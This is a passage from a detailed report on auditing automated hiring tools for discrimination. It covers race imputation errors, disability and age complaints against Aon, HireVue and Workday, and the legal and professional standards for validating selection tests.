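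| White | 75 white, 25 Black | 45 + 10 | 55% |

The measured ratio is 45 / 55, or 0.82, so a tool that fails the four-fifths rule appears to pass. This happens because mixing the groups makes their measured selection rates more alike. A tool with a much larger disparity would still fail. If the tool had advanced only 20 of the Black applicants, the true ratio would be 0.33 and the measured ratio would be 0.60.

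McCartan and colleagues say that BISG's errors generally shrink estimates of racial disparities in this way, but non-random errors can also exaggerate them. In the earlier example of a segregated city, the tool advanced 30% of applicants from the mostly Black postcode and 60% from the mostly white one, and the true impact ratio was 0.67. An auditor who guessed race from the postcode would get 30 / 60, or 0.50, because the auditor and the tool would both be sorting people by postcode.

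Changing surnames at marriage causes another kind of error. If an Asian American woman marries a white man called Miller and takes his name, BISG will probably count her as white. *Gendered Misclassification from Surname-Based Race Imputation* (2026) points out that this mistake mainly affects women in interracial marriages, whose careers and incomes may differ from those of other women in their group. An audit's results for Asian women could therefore be wrong even if its results for Asian men were sound.

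McCartan and colleagues propose a correction that cut the error by up to 84% when they tested it on party registration among voters in North Carolina. The correction assumes that, among people with the same race, address and other recorded characteristics, surname is unrelated to the outcome. That may be reasonable for voters, but it is doubtful for a hiring tool that reads names, since the tool may score two Black applicants differently because one has a more distinctively Black surname. The correction would then assume that part of the bias the auditor is looking for does not exist.

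### What people say about themselves

Asking applicants avoids these errors but leaves gaps in the data. Only about 40% of pymetrics' applicants stated their race, and most of New York's published audits have missing answers. Companies can at least disclose how they handled the gaps. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) lists nine items that an audit should report so that readers can interpret its figures. None of them requires a company to collect more demographic data.

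A person's own answer can also differ from how others see them. Suppose a white woman takes the surname Garcia when she marries, and a hiring tool marks down Hispanic names. She ticks "white" on the form, so the audit records her low score as a white applicant's and understates the penalty for Hispanic names. Comparing scores by surname would detect that penalty. Self-reported labels are better for testing whether Hispanic applicants do worse, and surnames are better for testing whether the tool penalises people who appear to be Hispanic. An auditor could report both, provided the surname results were described as applying to applicants with certain surnames and not to Hispanic applicants.

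Official forms limit people to broad categories, such as Asian, which can hide differences between the groups within them. Suppose a tool advances 50% of white applicants, 30 of 50 applicants of Indian descent and 15 of 50 of Vietnamese descent. The combined rate for these Asian applicants is 45%, or 0.9 times the white rate, but the rate for Vietnamese applicants alone is 30%, or 0.6 times the white rate. Inferred labels can hide the same differences, since BISG uses similarly broad categories.

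New York's 2% rule lets auditors omit the ratios for small groups. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) argues that the rule systematically excludes Native Americans, Pacific Islanders and others whom the law is meant to protect, and recommends abolishing it. The omissions are optional, but auditors do make them. Abolishing the rule would produce more ratios based on only a few people, so auditors would also need to show how uncertain each ratio was.

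### New York's ban on inferred labels

DCWP, New York's enforcement agency, says in its FAQ that employers may not impute or infer applicants' demographic information. The only reason it gives is that the audit must use historical data from real use of the tool.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that, oddly, the ban applies even if the hiring tool itself infers people's race. If a tool guessed that some applicants were Black and used those guesses to score them, the auditor could not use the same guesses to check whether the tool treated those applicants worse.

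The exception concerns test data, which auditors may use when historical data is too scarce. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, by staff of the auditing firm BABL AI, reports that regulators indicated in a public question session and later exchanges that inferred labels may be acceptable as test data. The FAQ does not mention this, but it does say that employers who collect no demographic data can use test data. An employer that never asked applicants about race might therefore be able to use inferred labels that would be forbidden to an employer that asked and received enough answers.

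BABL AI's criteria are stricter than the city's. They require a company that uses inferred labels to identify its method, justify it and show how errors in the labels affect the impact ratios. In the example above, an auditor who knew that a quarter of the labels were wrong could work backwards from the measured ratio of 0.82 to the true ratio of 0.67. But the auditor would need to know the error rate among these particular applicants, which requires asking at least some of them which group they belong to.

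### Whether race can be switched or removed

More accurate software would weaken the ICO's complaint about accuracy, but not the complaint about essentialism. Sloane and colleagues object to hiring tools that rest on "pseudo-scientific essentialized understandings of human nature and capability", and they fault auditing standards for not addressing those assumptions. An auditor who guesses race from a name or a face risks a similar mistake about group membership. Even if every guess were right, the practice could encourage the belief that race is a fixed inner property that shows on the outside.

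In a 2019 article on counterfactual thinking about racial discrimination, the legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann made a related criticism of experiments that change an applicant's apparent race and keep everything else the same. She argued that this design treats race as a detachable attribute, when a racial category consists largely of the social meanings and relations attached to it. For example, a CV might mention a Black students' association. If the experimenter changes only the name, an employer would infer something different from that line, because the applicant now appears to be a white person who joined a Black association. Deleting the line as well would mean the two candidates no longer have the same experience.

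Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu extended the argument to software in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* (2020). Many computer scientists draw sex as a point in a diagram, with arrows leading to its effects, such as a person's choice of subject at university. They then calculate what would happen if they changed one arrow and left the rest alone. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that many of these supposed effects are part of what being a woman means in a given society, so no separate "sex" remains once they are removed. They argue that anyone trying to identify discrimination must first describe what belonging to the group involves, and then argue about which ways of acting on it are wrong.

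An experimenter can answer that changing a name does not require a theory of race. If a tool scores otherwise identical CVs differently under two names, the names affect its scores, and an employer will rarely have a good reason for that. The criticism is more damaging to claims that an experiment has measured the effect of race itself, or separated it cleanly from the effect of education. An impact ratio avoids most of the problem because it compares the share of each group that advanced, which does not require imagining anyone as a member of another group.

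In *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (2022), Eleanor Drage and Kerry Mackereth of the University of Cambridge make a similar argument against vendors who say their tools remove race and gender from hiring. They argue that race and gender are systems of power that shape people's whole lives, so a vendor cannot simply delete them. They also warn that employers may buy such a tool instead of changing how they treat people.

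A vendor could still fairly claim that removing names prevents a tool from reacting to them directly. However, some companies in the ICO's audits relied on removing demographic details and proxies instead of comparing results between groups. Those companies could not tell whether they had removed enough, because checking would require demographic labels.

### Why auditors still need categories

Discrimination law protects people as members of groups, and showing that a practice excludes a group requires counting its members. Adverse impact against Black applicants in 82 pymetrics positions was discovered only because some applicants had stated their race on a form. Without those answers, the disparities would have been just as large, but neither the applicants nor a court would have had the figures to prove them.

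An auditor can also count people by race without assuming that race is innate. Citizenship is a legal invention, yet an employer can count its French staff and discriminate against those who are not French. Similarly, a ticked box can record which group a person identifies with, or expects others to place them in, without implying anything about their character or ability. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann dispute what makes someone a member of a racial group, not whether such groups exist.

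This defence justifies asking applicants about their race and counting the answers. It may sometimes justify using names to estimate results for whole groups, if applicants cannot be asked and the auditor reports the likely error. It does not justify a company putting a guess about someone's ethnicity in their file or letting recruiters search by it.

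## Disability and age complaints that bias audits do not test

New York's bias audits compare applicants by sex and race, not by disability or age. Applicants who believe a hiring tool rejected them because they are autistic, deaf or over 40 have to complain to an agency or go to court. In three disputes, over a personality test, a recorded interview and CV-screening software, applicants allege, but have not proven, harms that an impact ratio can easily miss.

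### Personality questions that resemble an autism questionnaire

In May 2024 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a US civil rights group, asked the Federal Trade Commission to investigate Aon, a consultancy that says it gives more than 30 million assessments a year. The ACLU argued that Aon was deceiving employers by advertising tests as "bias-free" when they carried a high risk of discrimination.

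Candidates taking Aon's personality test, ADEPT-15, see two statements at a time and must choose the one they agree with more. The test scores 15 traits, ten of them drawn from the Big Five, and selects later statements based on earlier answers. The ACLU compared some of these statements with two questionnaires that clinicians use when assessing people for autism.

| ADEPT-15 | Autism questionnaires |
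|---|---|
| "I have difficulty determining how someone feels by looking at their face" | "It can be very hard to read someone's face" |
| "I tend to avoid large groups of people" | "I like to be by myself as much as I can" |
| "I do better when things are consistent and predictable" | "I prefer to do things the same way over and over again" |

Some of the ADEPT-15 wording comes from an autistic applicant's memory, so it may not be exact. The ACLU also links two of the traits, "positivity" and "composure", to depression and anxiety. It cites a 2019 meta-analysis in which autism was associated with higher neuroticism and lower scores on the other four Big Five traits.

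The overlap is a good reason to suspect the test, but showing that ADEPT-15 rejects autistic applicants more often would require their scores. Many people who avoid large groups are not autistic, and some jobs do require reading faces. But Aon markets ADEPT-15 for every kind of role and includes it in a set of tests for drivers and machine operators. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), an employer whose test tends to screen out disabled people must show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. This would be hard to show if the test counted a dislike of crowds against applicants for truck-driving jobs.

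Aon's own figures also cast doubt on what the test measures. When people took ADEPT-15 twice, two weeks apart, 10 of the 15 traits had a reliability below 0.7, the minimum Aon tells employers to look for. The lowest was 0.44, for "awareness", the trait closest to the autism questionnaires. If scores follow a bell curve, two candidates' order on that trait would reverse on a retest more than a third of the time.

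Aon told employers that its tests had "no adverse impact" and told candidates that there was "no possibility of bias". It also advertised ADEPT-15 as designed to have minimal differences by disability status. According to the ACLU, Aon's 166-page technical manual describes only one step towards that goal. Outside lawyers reviewed the test's statements and had words such as "seeing" and "hearing" changed or removed. These edits would help blind and deaf candidates but not autistic or depressed ones.

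The complaint covers two more products. vidAssess-AI transcribes video interviews and marks phrases as good or bad signs of the ADEPT-15 traits, so any fault in the personality test would carry over. gridChallenge is a memory game. In Aon's own study, Black test-takers scored 0.48 standard deviations below white test-takers on average. If half of white applicants passed, about 32% of Black applicants would, an impact ratio of 0.63. The ratio would reach 0.8 only if the employer passed about 80% of white applicants. A bias audit could detect this racial gap. According to the ACLU's *Model Cards for gridChallenge ADEPT 15 and vidAssess* (2024), it is unknown whether anyone has checked the game for effects on disabled people.

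An applicant named Jones has since sued Aon and an employer over the same tests, in *2025 Complaint against AON and MarketStar* (2025). One piece of evidence in Aon's favour is a case study in its advertising, in which candidates who reported a disability passed at a similar rate to those who did not.

### Why a group ratio fits disability badly

Similar pass rates are much less reassuring for disability than in a comparison of men and women, because disability covers conditions that have little in common. Suppose 100 of an employer's applicants have a disability. Ten are autistic, and the other 90 have conditions such as diabetes or back pain that don't affect their results on a personality test. The test advances half of the applicants without disabilities, 45 of the 90, and two of the ten autistic applicants. The pass rate for disabled applicants is 47%, which is 0.94 times the rate for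 applicants without disabilities. For autistic applicants the ratio is 0.4, but that figure is based on ten people.

The auditor would probably not know who those ten were. The ADA generally bars employers from asking about disability before a job offer, except in voluntary surveys, and applicants may fear that disclosing a disability will count against them. If one in five disabled applicants disclosed, the auditor could count 20, about two of them autistic.

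Pooling data from many employers would produce larger samples, but the law also protects disabled people as individuals. An employer must make reasonable accommodations, such as extra time or captions, for an applicant who needs them. A company could advance deaf and hearing applicants at the same rate and still break the law by refusing captions to one applicant who needed them.

These difficulties may partly explain why vendors give disability little attention. Matt Scherer of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Law360 that vendors mostly ignore how their products affect disabled people, and that they neglect disability more than race, gender or age.

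### A deaf employee's recorded interview

In March 2025 the ACLU, Public Justice and others complained to Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC about HireVue and the tax software company Intuit (Public Justice, 2025). They acted for D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who speaks with a deaf accent.

According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), D.K. had worked at Intuit every tax season since late 2019, earned a bonus each year and helped lead a team of about 400. In 2024 her manager encouraged her to apply for a promotion, which required a HireVue interview. She asked for a human captioner. Intuit replied that the software had subtitles, but she couldn't find that option and had to rely on her browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes. Intuit rejected her in August. In September she received an email with advice to give more concise answers and "practice active listening".

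The complaint alleges that D.K. could not be sure what the interview questions were. It also alleges that HireVue's software, which can transcribe speech and score the transcript, probably scored her answers inaccurately. The ACLU cites a study in which several speech recognition systems got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers, so a score based on such a transcript would not reflect what the candidate said.

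The second claim depends on whether software scored this interview, which the complaint does not establish. D.K. inferred from the email's return address and generic language that the feedback came from HireVue's automated analysis. If only people judged her answers, the argument about transcripts would no longer apply, but the claim about captions would remain. In an account for the ACLU of Florida, D.K. blamed both the software and the people who interpreted its results.

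D.K.'s earlier work at Intuit provides better evidence about speech recognition. In her first year, Intuit's software compared her phone calls with a script and reported that she was departing from it. She and her manager concluded that the software was misrecognizing her accented speech. Customers who spoke with her rated her well, which suggests that the software was at fault rather than her ability to make herself understood. Intuit moved her to written chats and kept using the measure.

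### When manner stands in for ability

"Active listening" is partly a judgement of manner, like judgements of eye contact, tone or pace. HireVue has stopped analysing faces, but an interviewer or a speech-processing program can still treat a long pause as a sign of ignorance or a flat voice as a sign of indifference. Many autistic people avoid eye contact, stammering can cause pauses, and depression can flatten the voice. The same judgement can therefore be both an unfounded inference and a proxy for disability.

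Suppose 20 of 1,000 applicants stammer, and a tool fails anyone whose answers contain long pauses, although pauses are unrelated to how well these applicants know the job. The tool fails 16 of the 20 who stammer and 98 of the other 980.

All 114 people who fail lose out because of a worthless inference, but people who stammer are eight times as likely to fail as those who don't. They still make up only 14% of the people who fail, so an auditor who used pauses to guess who stammers would usually be wrong. The auditor might then conclude that pauses are not a proxy for stammering, a mistake that is easy to make when a condition is rare.

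How someone communicates is sometimes part of the job. A radio presenter has to speak at a steady pace. A tax adviser has to explain things clearly, but can do that in writing, as D.K. had for years. The employer needs to decide what result the job requires before judging how a candidate achieves it.

### Trials and item reviews

A suitable audit of a personality test would review each statement. The ACLU cites specialists in employee selection who recommend this kind of "sensitivity review" and say the reviewers could include clinical psychologists. The ACLU would also consult autistic people. The reviewers would consider whether each statement resembles a symptom, whether a disabled person would understand it differently, and whether the job requires what it describes. They might drop the statement about reading faces from a test for drivers. A preference for predictable work could be an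 advantage in some jobs.

To test a spoken interview for accessibility, the vendor could record 30 deaf volunteers answering the usual questions and have people transcribe the recordings accurately. It would then score each answer from both the accurate transcript and the automatic one. If the average score fell from 72 to 58 with the automatic transcripts, the transcription would be the cause, since the answers were the same. The trial compares each volunteer's own scores, so it does not need a large sample, and job applicants do not have to disclose a disability. The vendor could also repeat the interview with and without captions, using different questions of equal difficulty.

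Neither method would show that the scores predict good work. An employer could check this by testing disabled employees whose performance it already knows. No trial can include every condition, so applicants still need to know what a test involves and how to ask for an alternative. D.K.'s invitation gave an address for technical support but did not mention accommodations.

### What the court held about Workday

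The best-known lawsuit over a hiring tool is against its vendor, Workday, rather than the employers that use it. Workday's software collects and screens job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and got none. One rejection came at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied.

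Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint but let him revise it. When she ruled on the revised version in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), she had to assume that his factual allegations were true and decide whether they could support a claim.

| Claim or theory | Outcome in July 2024 |
|---|---|
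| Workday is liable as an agent of employers | May proceed |
| Workday is liable as an employment agency | Dismissed |
| Workday is liable as an indirect employer | Not decided |
| Disparate impact by race, age and disability | May proceed |
| Intentional discrimination by race and age | Dismissed, but Mobley may ask to revive it if he finds evidence of intent |
| Aiding employers' discrimination under California law | Dismissed, with permission to revise |

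Federal discrimination law defines "employer" to include an employer's agents. Lin held that a vendor can be such an agent if employers have delegated a traditional function to it, such as rejecting applicants, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged this. A spreadsheet maker would not be an agent if an employer used its spreadsheet to filter out older applicants, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire. Lin also imagined a vendor that secretly screened out graduates of historically Black colleges. If only employers could be liable, and they did not know about the screening, it appeared that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination.

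The judge did not find that Workday is in fact an agent, or that its software discriminated against anyone. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a ruling that Workday can be treated as an employer "because it performs screening functions", but at that stage Mobley had only alleged that it does. The mistake is easy to make because one sentence of the order states that Workday "does qualify as an agent" before adding that its tools "are alleged to" reject candidates.

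Lin also accepted that the software could plausibly have inferred Mobley's race from his degree from a historically Black college, Morehouse, and his age from his 1995 graduation. Mobley bases part of his disability claim on personality tests, saying that people with depression and anxiety are likely to do worse on them.

His rejections are enough to start a lawsuit but are weak proof of bias. An applicant with a 2% chance at each of 100 jobs would be rejected from all of them about 13% of the time. A rejection in the middle of the night suggests that a computer sent it, but the computer might have been applying a simple rule the employer set.

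### The age claim and the missing ages

On May 16, 2025, Lin let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age claim as a "collective", a group lawsuit that people must choose to join. She reasoned that Workday's alleged use of AI to "score, sort, rank, or screen applicants" was a unified policy, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. The central issue was whether the system had a disparate impact on people over 40, and common evidence could settle that even if employers used the recommendations differently. Workday could challenge the grouping later, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In July 2025, Workday failed to narrow the collective, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

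Lin's rulings in 2026 mostly concerned which claims could go forward. On March 6 she found that the plaintiffs, who now included three other applicants, had not connected their claims under California law to the state, and she let them try again. She also let one of them, Jill Hughes, revise a disability claim. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Heather Bussing summed up the order's effect as "not much, carry on" and thought press reports had made too much of it.

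On June 22 Lin allowed the revised California claims because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there. She also let Hughes argue that hiring tools can treat medical leave, or patterns that suggest treatment and recovery, as proxies for illness. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* that she was deciding only whether Hughes could add the allegation, not whether it was true. Lin had not given permission to add one plaintiff's new claim of bias against Asian Americans or a theory that Workday was liable for how it hires its own staff, so she threw out both. In July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal a ruling that job applicants, as well as employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under federal age law.

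An impact ratio works much better for age than for disability, because everyone has an age and the law sets a threshold at 40. With applicants' birth dates and results, an auditor could calculate the ratio for each job. But Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that, according to Workday's filings, the plaintiffs' expert in that case did not analyse age because the data they obtained contained no ages.

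A ruling on May 29, 2026 made applicant records and bias-testing data harder to get. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that Workday did not have to hand over its customers' applicant records because it did not control them, although some of those customers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday. She also held that Workday could keep its own bias-testing data secret, because its lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. She decided that Workday had not waived this legal privilege by mentioning its bias testing in a public fact sheet. Workday did have to produce documents reporting the makeup of its own workforce. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise other companies to put their bias testing under lawyers' direction too. A vendor that does so can advertise its bias testing while keeping the results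 from the people it rejects.

On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to deny the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features ever scored most of the people who joined. It also says the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.

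That comparison shows that a rejection is not evidence of AI screening, but the features could still make a difference. If employers without them rejected 95% of older applicants and employers with them rejected 98%, almost everyone would report rejections from both, yet the features would have cut older applicants' chances by more than half. Testing this would require success rates by age at both sets of employers. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

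### Scores as consumer reports

Applicants filed *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* in a California court in January 2026, and their claim does not require comparing groups. *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) describes their allegation that Eightfold gathers data from applicants' social media profiles and scores how likely they are to succeed. The plaintiffs argue that this makes Eightfold a consumer reporting agency, like a company that runs credit checks, and that it gave applicants neither notice of the reports nor a way to challenge them.

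If the court agrees, applicants could see what such a vendor holds about them and dispute errors, whatever their age or disability. This would help most with factual errors. If the same rules covered interview software, for example, someone in D.K.'s position could correct a garbled transcript. A low estimate of future success would be harder to dispute, because the applicant has no correct figure to offer instead.

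## What the written standards require

An auditor who doubts that a score means anything needs a written standard to cite when asking for evidence. In the United States the main one is the EEOC's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures* (1978), which four federal agencies adopted together. The guidelines set out in detail how an employer can show that a test works, but they generally require this only after the test has produced a disparity. The federal government is now trying to withdraw them. Occupational psychologists' professional standards call for evidence in every case, but employers are free to ignore them. Newer AI standards mostly cover how companies organise their work.

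### When an employer has to produce evidence

Under the guidelines, a selection procedure with an adverse impact by race, sex or ethnic group counts as discriminatory unless the employer has validated it or can justify it in another way that federal law allows. If there is no adverse impact, the EEOC encourages employers to use valid procedures but does not require them to.

Suppose two employers each receive applications from 1,000 Black and 1,000 white people. One uses software that judges character from handwriting and rejects 70% of each group, or 1,400 people in total. The other uses a job knowledge test that advances 50% of the white applicants and 35% of the Black applicants. Research supports job knowledge tests but not handwriting analysis. Yet only the second employer has to produce evidence for its method, because its impact ratio is 0.7.

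This limit makes sense in a discrimination law, since Title VII does not forbid poor hiring decisions in themselves. But it leaves unfounded inferences to other laws. New York's Local Law 144 uses the same impact ratio, but a low ratio does not trigger a duty to validate the hiring tool, as it can under federal rules.

The agencies also look first at the result of the whole hiring process, which the guidelines call the "bottom line". Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 white applicants and 30 of 100 Black applicants, and a recruiter then hires ten from each group. The tool's ratio is 0.6, but the ratio for the whole process is 1, so the agencies would usually take no action over the tool. The rejected applicants could still sue, because the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result does not excuse a discriminatory step.

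The guidelines do not cover recruitment, so they would not apply to software that only decides who sees a job advertisement. They also leave out age and disability, and they have no separate test for proxies. Employers keep records by sex and for five racial and ethnic groups.

### Three routes to validation

A criterion-related study, one of three kinds an employer can use to validate a test, checks whether scores correlate with job performance. The EEOC generally accepts a correlation that is statistically significant at the 5% level and sets no minimum for the correlation's size. In a study of 5,000 workers, a correlation of 0.03 would be significant, even though the higher scorer of two workers would be the better performer only about 51% of the time. The agencies therefore promise a close review when a large study finds a low correlation and the test has a large adverse impact. Small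 studies can miss a real correlation. With 50 workers, the sample correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, and a test whose true correlation was 0.2 would reach that level less than a third of the time.

A content study shows that the test is a fair sample of the work, as a typing test is for a typist. Employers cannot use a content study to justify tests of traits such as personality, judgment or leadership. A vendor could not defend a "leadership" score by pointing out that its interview questions were about leading a team.

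A construct validity study has to support every link in an inference, such as from a CV to conscientiousness to job performance, and normally includes a criterion-related study. The EEOC warned that this would be "extensive and arduous". Sloane and colleagues proposed a similar examination of assumptions 43 years later, but theirs would not require finding a disparity first.

Other parts of the guidelines suit modern hiring tools well. For example, employers may not cite a test's name, its advertising, testimonials or the number of companies using it as evidence of validity, so Crystal's claim about its Fortune 500 customers would not qualify.

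The guidelines also warn about patterns that arise by chance, a particular risk for software with as many inputs as HireVue's. They recommend large samples or cross-validation, which means checking the result on new people.

### How a rule of thumb became a target

Many software developers treat the four-fifths rule as a definition of disparate impact instead of a screening heuristic. Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, trace this to a computer science paper from 2015, which defined a dataset as having disparate impact if

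P(selected | minority group) / P(selected | majority group) ≤ 0.8

This formula leaves out the agencies' judgement and the employer's chance to justify the test. Developers also apply it outside employment, where the four-fifths rule has no official role. It compares the minority with the majority, while the original rule compares each group with the group that has the highest selection rate. If a tool advances 50% of white applicants and 70% of Asian applicants, the formula gives 70 / 50, or 1.4, which is above the threshold. Under the guidelines, the ratio for white applicants is 50 / 70, or 0.71, which is below it.

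Watkins and colleagues found that six of the seven fairness toolkits they examined, which are software packages for testing models, suggested the 80% threshold. Developers had downloaded the open-source packages at least 600,000 times. One of them, Aequitas, also applied the threshold to other measures, such as how often a model wrongly gives people a positive result. Pymetrics' package described 0.8 as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". The seventh toolkit, Microsoft's Fairlearn, suggested no threshold, but at least one data scientist who used it looked for one in another toolkit and found the 80% figure.

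Some toolkits also offer a method that changes the data until the ratio passes. In *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, Raghavan and Kim (2024) warn that developers can game such measures once satisfying them becomes a goal of model building.

A vendor can even do this by accident. Suppose it builds ten versions of a model, and each would advance 50% of men and 38% of women in the long run, so the true ratio is 0.76. It tests each version on a different sample of 1,000 men and 1,000 women. Each version has about a 16% chance of scoring above 0.8 by luck, so the chance that at least one appears to pass is about 82%. If the vendor releases that version, applicants will still face a ratio of 0.76. Testing the chosen version again on new people would usually expose the problem.

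Watkins and colleagues go too far in calling the four-fifths ratio irrelevant to a legal finding, because a low ratio can prompt an agency to investigate. A threshold to meet also gives vendors a reason to look for fairer versions of their models, as pymetrics did. *AI Bias Panel Shows EEOC Should Ditch Four-Fifths Rule*, a Law360 article by plaintiffs' lawyers, nevertheless calls for the EEOC to abandon the rule.

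### The psychologists' standard

The Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), a US professional association, publishes *Principles for the Validation and Use of Personnel Selection Procedures*, last revised in 2018. The Principles call for evidence for whatever an employer concludes from a score, whether or not the score has an adverse impact. The handwriting software would fail this standard even though it rejects both groups at the same rate.

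In 2023 SIOP added guidance that applies the same standards to AI-based assessments as to other tests. Scores should be related to the job, predict performance, stay consistent on retesting and be fair to different groups, and developers should document how they built the assessments. Humantic AI's scores changed when a CV contained a LinkedIn link, so they would have trouble meeting the consistency requirement.

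The Principles do not treat unequal selection rates as proof of bias. They recommend checking whether the same score predicts the same performance in each group, usually with a regression:

performance = a + b × score + c × group + d × (score × group)

Here "group" might be 1 for women and 0 for men. If c and d are both zero, a given score predicts the same performance for both groups. If women who score 65 later average a performance rating of 3.4 and men who score 65 average 3.0, the tool underrates women at that score. The federal guidelines contain a similar idea, but they call for this kind of study only when adverse impact has been found and the employer has enough data.

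This check can reveal a proxy's effect without identifying the proxy. In the earlier example of a tool that deducted 5 points for playing netball, a netball player who scored 65 was as well qualified as a non-player who scored 70. Most of the players were women, so women would tend to do better in the job than men with the same score.

But the check needs performance data for enough people in each group, and employers have none for the applicants they rejected. Biased ratings can also hide the problem. If managers mark women down by as much as the tool does, the tool appears fair.

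The Principles are voluntary, and SIOP does not certify hiring tools. Its members develop and validate tests for a living, so a vendor can usually find an expert who will interpret the evidence favorably. But the federal guidelines are meant to be consistent with accepted professional standards, and an expert witness can use the Principles to challenge a test in court.

### Technical standards for AI

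ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, describes a management system for companies that develop or use AI. To be certified by an outside firm, a company has to assess how its systems may affect individuals and groups, and validate those systems. But in software engineering, validation means checking that a product meets the requirements for its intended use. A vendor could require its software to return a score within two seconds and to keep every impact ratio above 0.8. With enough applicants, a random number generator would meet both requirements. The certificate is therefore evidence of how the company manages its work, but little evidence of whether its "conscientiousness" score measures conscientiousness.

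The same bodies published ISO/IEC TS 12791 in 2024, which covers ways to treat unwanted bias in models that sort people into classes or predict a number. Common methods are to rebalance the training data, constrain the model while it learns or adjust its output afterwards. US employers have to be careful when adjusting output, since Title VII forbids them to adjust test scores by race or sex.

Under IEEE 7003-2024, a standard from a professional association of engineers, developers keep a "bias profile", a record of how they considered bias throughout a system's life. The profile covers who the system may affect and whether the data represents them. It could help an auditor find out why a developer kept an input such as a postcode.

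The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) comes closest to addressing unfounded inference. Its 2022 publication on bias warns that developers tend to use the data they have instead of data that suits the purpose. Its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework lists "valid and reliable" among the characteristics of trustworthy AI and asks organisations to document "construct validation". Both documents are voluntary, and neither sets a pass mark.

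The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a standard on managing bias, prEN 18283, to support the EU AI Act. Its title includes the phrase "concepts, measures and requirements", which suggests more detail on measurement than ISO/IEC 42001 gives. Auditors cannot rely on it as a settled test until the text is final.

| Document and status in late 2026 | Proxies | Groups | Validity | Test or process |
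|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform Guidelines (withdrawal proposed) | No separate test | Sex and five racial or ethnic groups | Evidence required after adverse impact | Test |
| SIOP Principles and AI guidance (voluntary) | Indirectly, by comparing predictions | Depends on the job and data | Evidence expected in every case | Methods, no pass mark |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (published, certifiable) | No specific test | Company identifies them | Company sets the requirements | Process |
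| ISO/IEC TS 12791 (published) | Methods that may reduce their effect | Company identifies them | Not its subject | Process |
| IEEE 7003-2024 (published) | Developer records its choices | Developer identifies them | No set standard of proof | Process |
| NIST publications (voluntary) | Warning about unsuitable data | Depends on the use | Asks for documentation | Process |
| prEN 18283 (draft) | Not final | Not final | Not final | Not final |

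### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In January 2025, days after President Trump took office, the EEOC removed its guidance on AI hiring tools from its website. In April, Executive Order 14281 aimed to end the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The order's reason, as quoted by the Justice Department, was that such liability creates "a near insurmountable presumption" of discrimination wherever outcomes differ. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 directed NIST to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion from its risk framework.

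The pace increased after the Justice Department's opinion of June 9, 2026. On June 30 the EEOC rescinded two guidance documents nearly 40 years old (Husch Blackwell, *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*, 2026). In October it voted to rescind its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records (Colvin, *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission has also given up disparate-impact cases, arguing in part that they exceed its authority (Law360, *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*). It could still bring cases over deceptive claims like those alleged against HireVue and Aon.

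National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026) describes ten actions the agency plans, including rescinding the Uniform Guidelines and ending the annual workforce report that supplies the racial categories for New York's bias audits. Seyfarth calls that report the government's most comprehensive source of demographic data on US workforces and notes that the EEOC has explained little about why it plans to rescind the guidelines.

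The federal government stopped citing the guidelines in its own hiring rules on July 31, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, though agencies must still use job-related procedures. Change is slower for private employers. A lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* pointed out in June that the guidelines were still in the regulations and that courts continued to cite them.

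### The constitutional argument and its critics

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) starts from the rule that government may not discriminate by race or push others to do so. An employer that fears liability for a racial gap has a reason to change its hiring to shrink that gap. In *Ricci*, for example, New Haven threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam after white candidates did best. The Office concludes that disparate impact is constitutional only as a tool for detecting probable intentional discrimination. It borrows this approach from *Louisiana v. Callais*, a 2026 decision in which the Supreme Court narrowed the Voting Rights Act.

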